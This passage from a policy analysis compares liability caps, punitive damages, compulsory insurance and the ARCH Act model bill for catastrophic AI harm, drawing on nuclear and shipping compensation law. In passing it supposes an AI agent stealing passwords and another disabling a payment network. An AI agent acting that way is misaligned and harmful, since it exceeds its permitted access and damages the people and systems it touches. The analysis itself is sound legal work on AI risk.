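In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that liability suits AI because it "scales automatically with the risk". They compare it to a carbon price, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause and lets them choose how to reduce it. Nobody can measure the risk from an AI model well enough to tax it in advance, so the law has to make companies pay for the harm afterwards. A cap would stop that charge from rising just as accidents became catastrophic.

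They also warn that compulsory insurance cannot replace liability. If a company will never owe anything for a type of harm, its insurer has no reason to include that harm in the premium.

Weil accepts that liability stops deterring a company once the harm exceeds what it and its insurers can pay. An article in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Its developer would have no financial reason to care whether the toll was one million or two.

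Trout uses the same fact to defend a cap. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* instead proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victims' losses. A developer would pay them after a smaller accident that showed it had been risking a catastrophe.

Suppose a company's practices create a 10% chance of a $100 million accident. They also create a 0.01% chance of a related catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, of which the company could pay $100 billion. The part it could never pay for is $9.9 trillion, so the expected unpaid harm is:

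0.0001 × $9.9 trillion = $990 million

The smaller accident has only a one-in-ten chance of happening. To bring the company's expected punitive damages to that $990 million, a court would have to award ten times as much when the accident did happen, or $9.9 billion for an accident that cost $100 million. A liability cap of $5 billion would rule out such an award, but a cap of $200 billion would not.

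The award depends heavily on the jury's guess at the chance of catastrophe, and would rise to $99 billion if the jury put that chance at 0.1%. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to vary widely for this reason. Trout adds that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, that smaller accidents linked to a catastrophe may be hard to find, and that companies might spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

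Companies could also learn to prevent only the accidents that courts punish. A developer might stop its agent from stealing passwords without fixing what led it to steal them. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes this danger and proposes giving heavy weight to how far preventing the smaller accident would also prevent the catastrophe. He also acknowledges, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability works poorly for catastrophes that would probably come without warning.

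Trout would replace punitive damages with a fee that developers pay the government before each large training run. Surveys of experts would set the fee, and a scoring system would reward honest answers. The proposal is partly a response to the fees the government once charged nuclear plants, which were a fixed rate multiplied by the plant's maximum power. An owner could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely. A per-ton cap likewise doesn't change with how carefully the owner runs the ship.

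Weil accepts compulsory insurance. The notice for a talk he gave at Harvard College (2026) describes a plan that combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that rise as models become more dangerous. A law can therefore require insurance without capping a company's liability.

### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill for American states published in July 2026, would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute's accompanying summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is "locked inside" a few companies' labs. The claimants in the *Solong* case faced the same difficulty.

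Harm is catastrophic under the bill if it includes any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness of at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

The bill does not cap damages. It caps only the civil penalties a state attorney general can seek, at $5 million per violation, and that cap does not apply when the harm involves critical infrastructure. The bill also does not require developers to carry insurance. A developer with $10 billion that causes $30 billion of harm would owe the full amount, but victims would go without at least $20 billion unless the developer had chosen to buy insurance.

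Joint liability fills part of this gap. If the developer built its model on another frontier developer's model, victims could collect the whole loss from either company. This does not help if one company built the model alone.

The bill does not make deployers or users liable, but victims can still sue them under other laws. Trout's exclusive liability would take away those claims.

Deaths over twelve months count together toward the threshold, even if they come from separate accidents. A careful developer might owe nothing for 99 deaths and become strictly liable for all of them after one more. This is the reverse of Illinois SB 3444, under which a developer's liability could disappear once the harm was large enough. The bill also doesn't specify whether shops could recover profits they lost when an AI agent disabled a payment network.

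### What carries over from other compensation schemes

Kierans and colleagues think AI companies should remain responsible when someone else misuses their models, just as nuclear operators are if they fail to secure a plant. They also think the Price-Anderson Act shows that a cap can persuade companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. The Act is weak evidence for this, because although its cap encouraged companies to build reactors, they needed a licence to run one and had to follow the safety rules that came with it.

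The same paper points out that a cap "does not limit the actual risk of harm". It also notes that AI can become dangerous during training or while a company uses a model only internally, when outsiders may not know the model exists.

Tran finds strict liability, shared funds and channelling potentially useful, but doubts that channelling would work for AI. A reactor has one operator, while many companies may have shaped an AI product. If the law channelled liability to the company that sold a medical chatbot, the liable company might be a start-up with no money. Trout's proposal and the ARCH Act avoid this problem by channelling liability to the frontier developer. But victims in another country may find that developer hard to sue.

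Another model comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when international programmes compensated people injured by vaccines without making them prove fault, partly so that manufacturers would supply vaccines quickly. Tran sees a good case for similar no-fault payments for AI harms, but a much weaker one for funding them with public money. Vaccination protects the public, whereas AI companies mostly pursue private profit, so taxpayers could end up covering the losses while the companies kept the gains.

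### The nuclear exchange and the shipping one

In 1976 shipowners accepted higher liability limits in return for a cap that was harder to break. Claimants still generally had to prove that someone was at fault, and the 1976 Convention does not require owners to carry insurance. Separate conventions on particular kinds of harm, such as oil spills from tankers, impose both strict liability and compulsory insurance.

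The table applies five sets of rules to a $30 billion AI accident. The developer has $10 billion of its own and buys insurance only if the law requires it.

| Rules | Victims recover if the developer was careful | Victims recover if it was negligent |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no cap | $0 | $10 billion |
| Negligence, cap of $1 billion, as in shipping | $0 | $1 billion |
| Strict liability, no cap or required insurance, as in the ARCH Act | $10 billion | $10 billion |
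| Strict liability, $200 billion cap, $2 billion of required insurance, as Trout suggests | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Strict liability and an industry pool, as under Price-Anderson | $16.3 billion | $16.3 billion |

Victims receive more under the rule with the $16.3 billion cap than under the rules with no cap, because other companies contribute. Strict liability matters most when nobody was careless, or when victims cannot prove that anyone was.

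A shipowner can lose its liability cap through recklessness, although this almost never happens. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a reckless reactor owner keeps its cap but can lose its licence. AI developers do not need a licence, so a law that let them keep a cap despite recklessness would have to punish recklessness in some other way.
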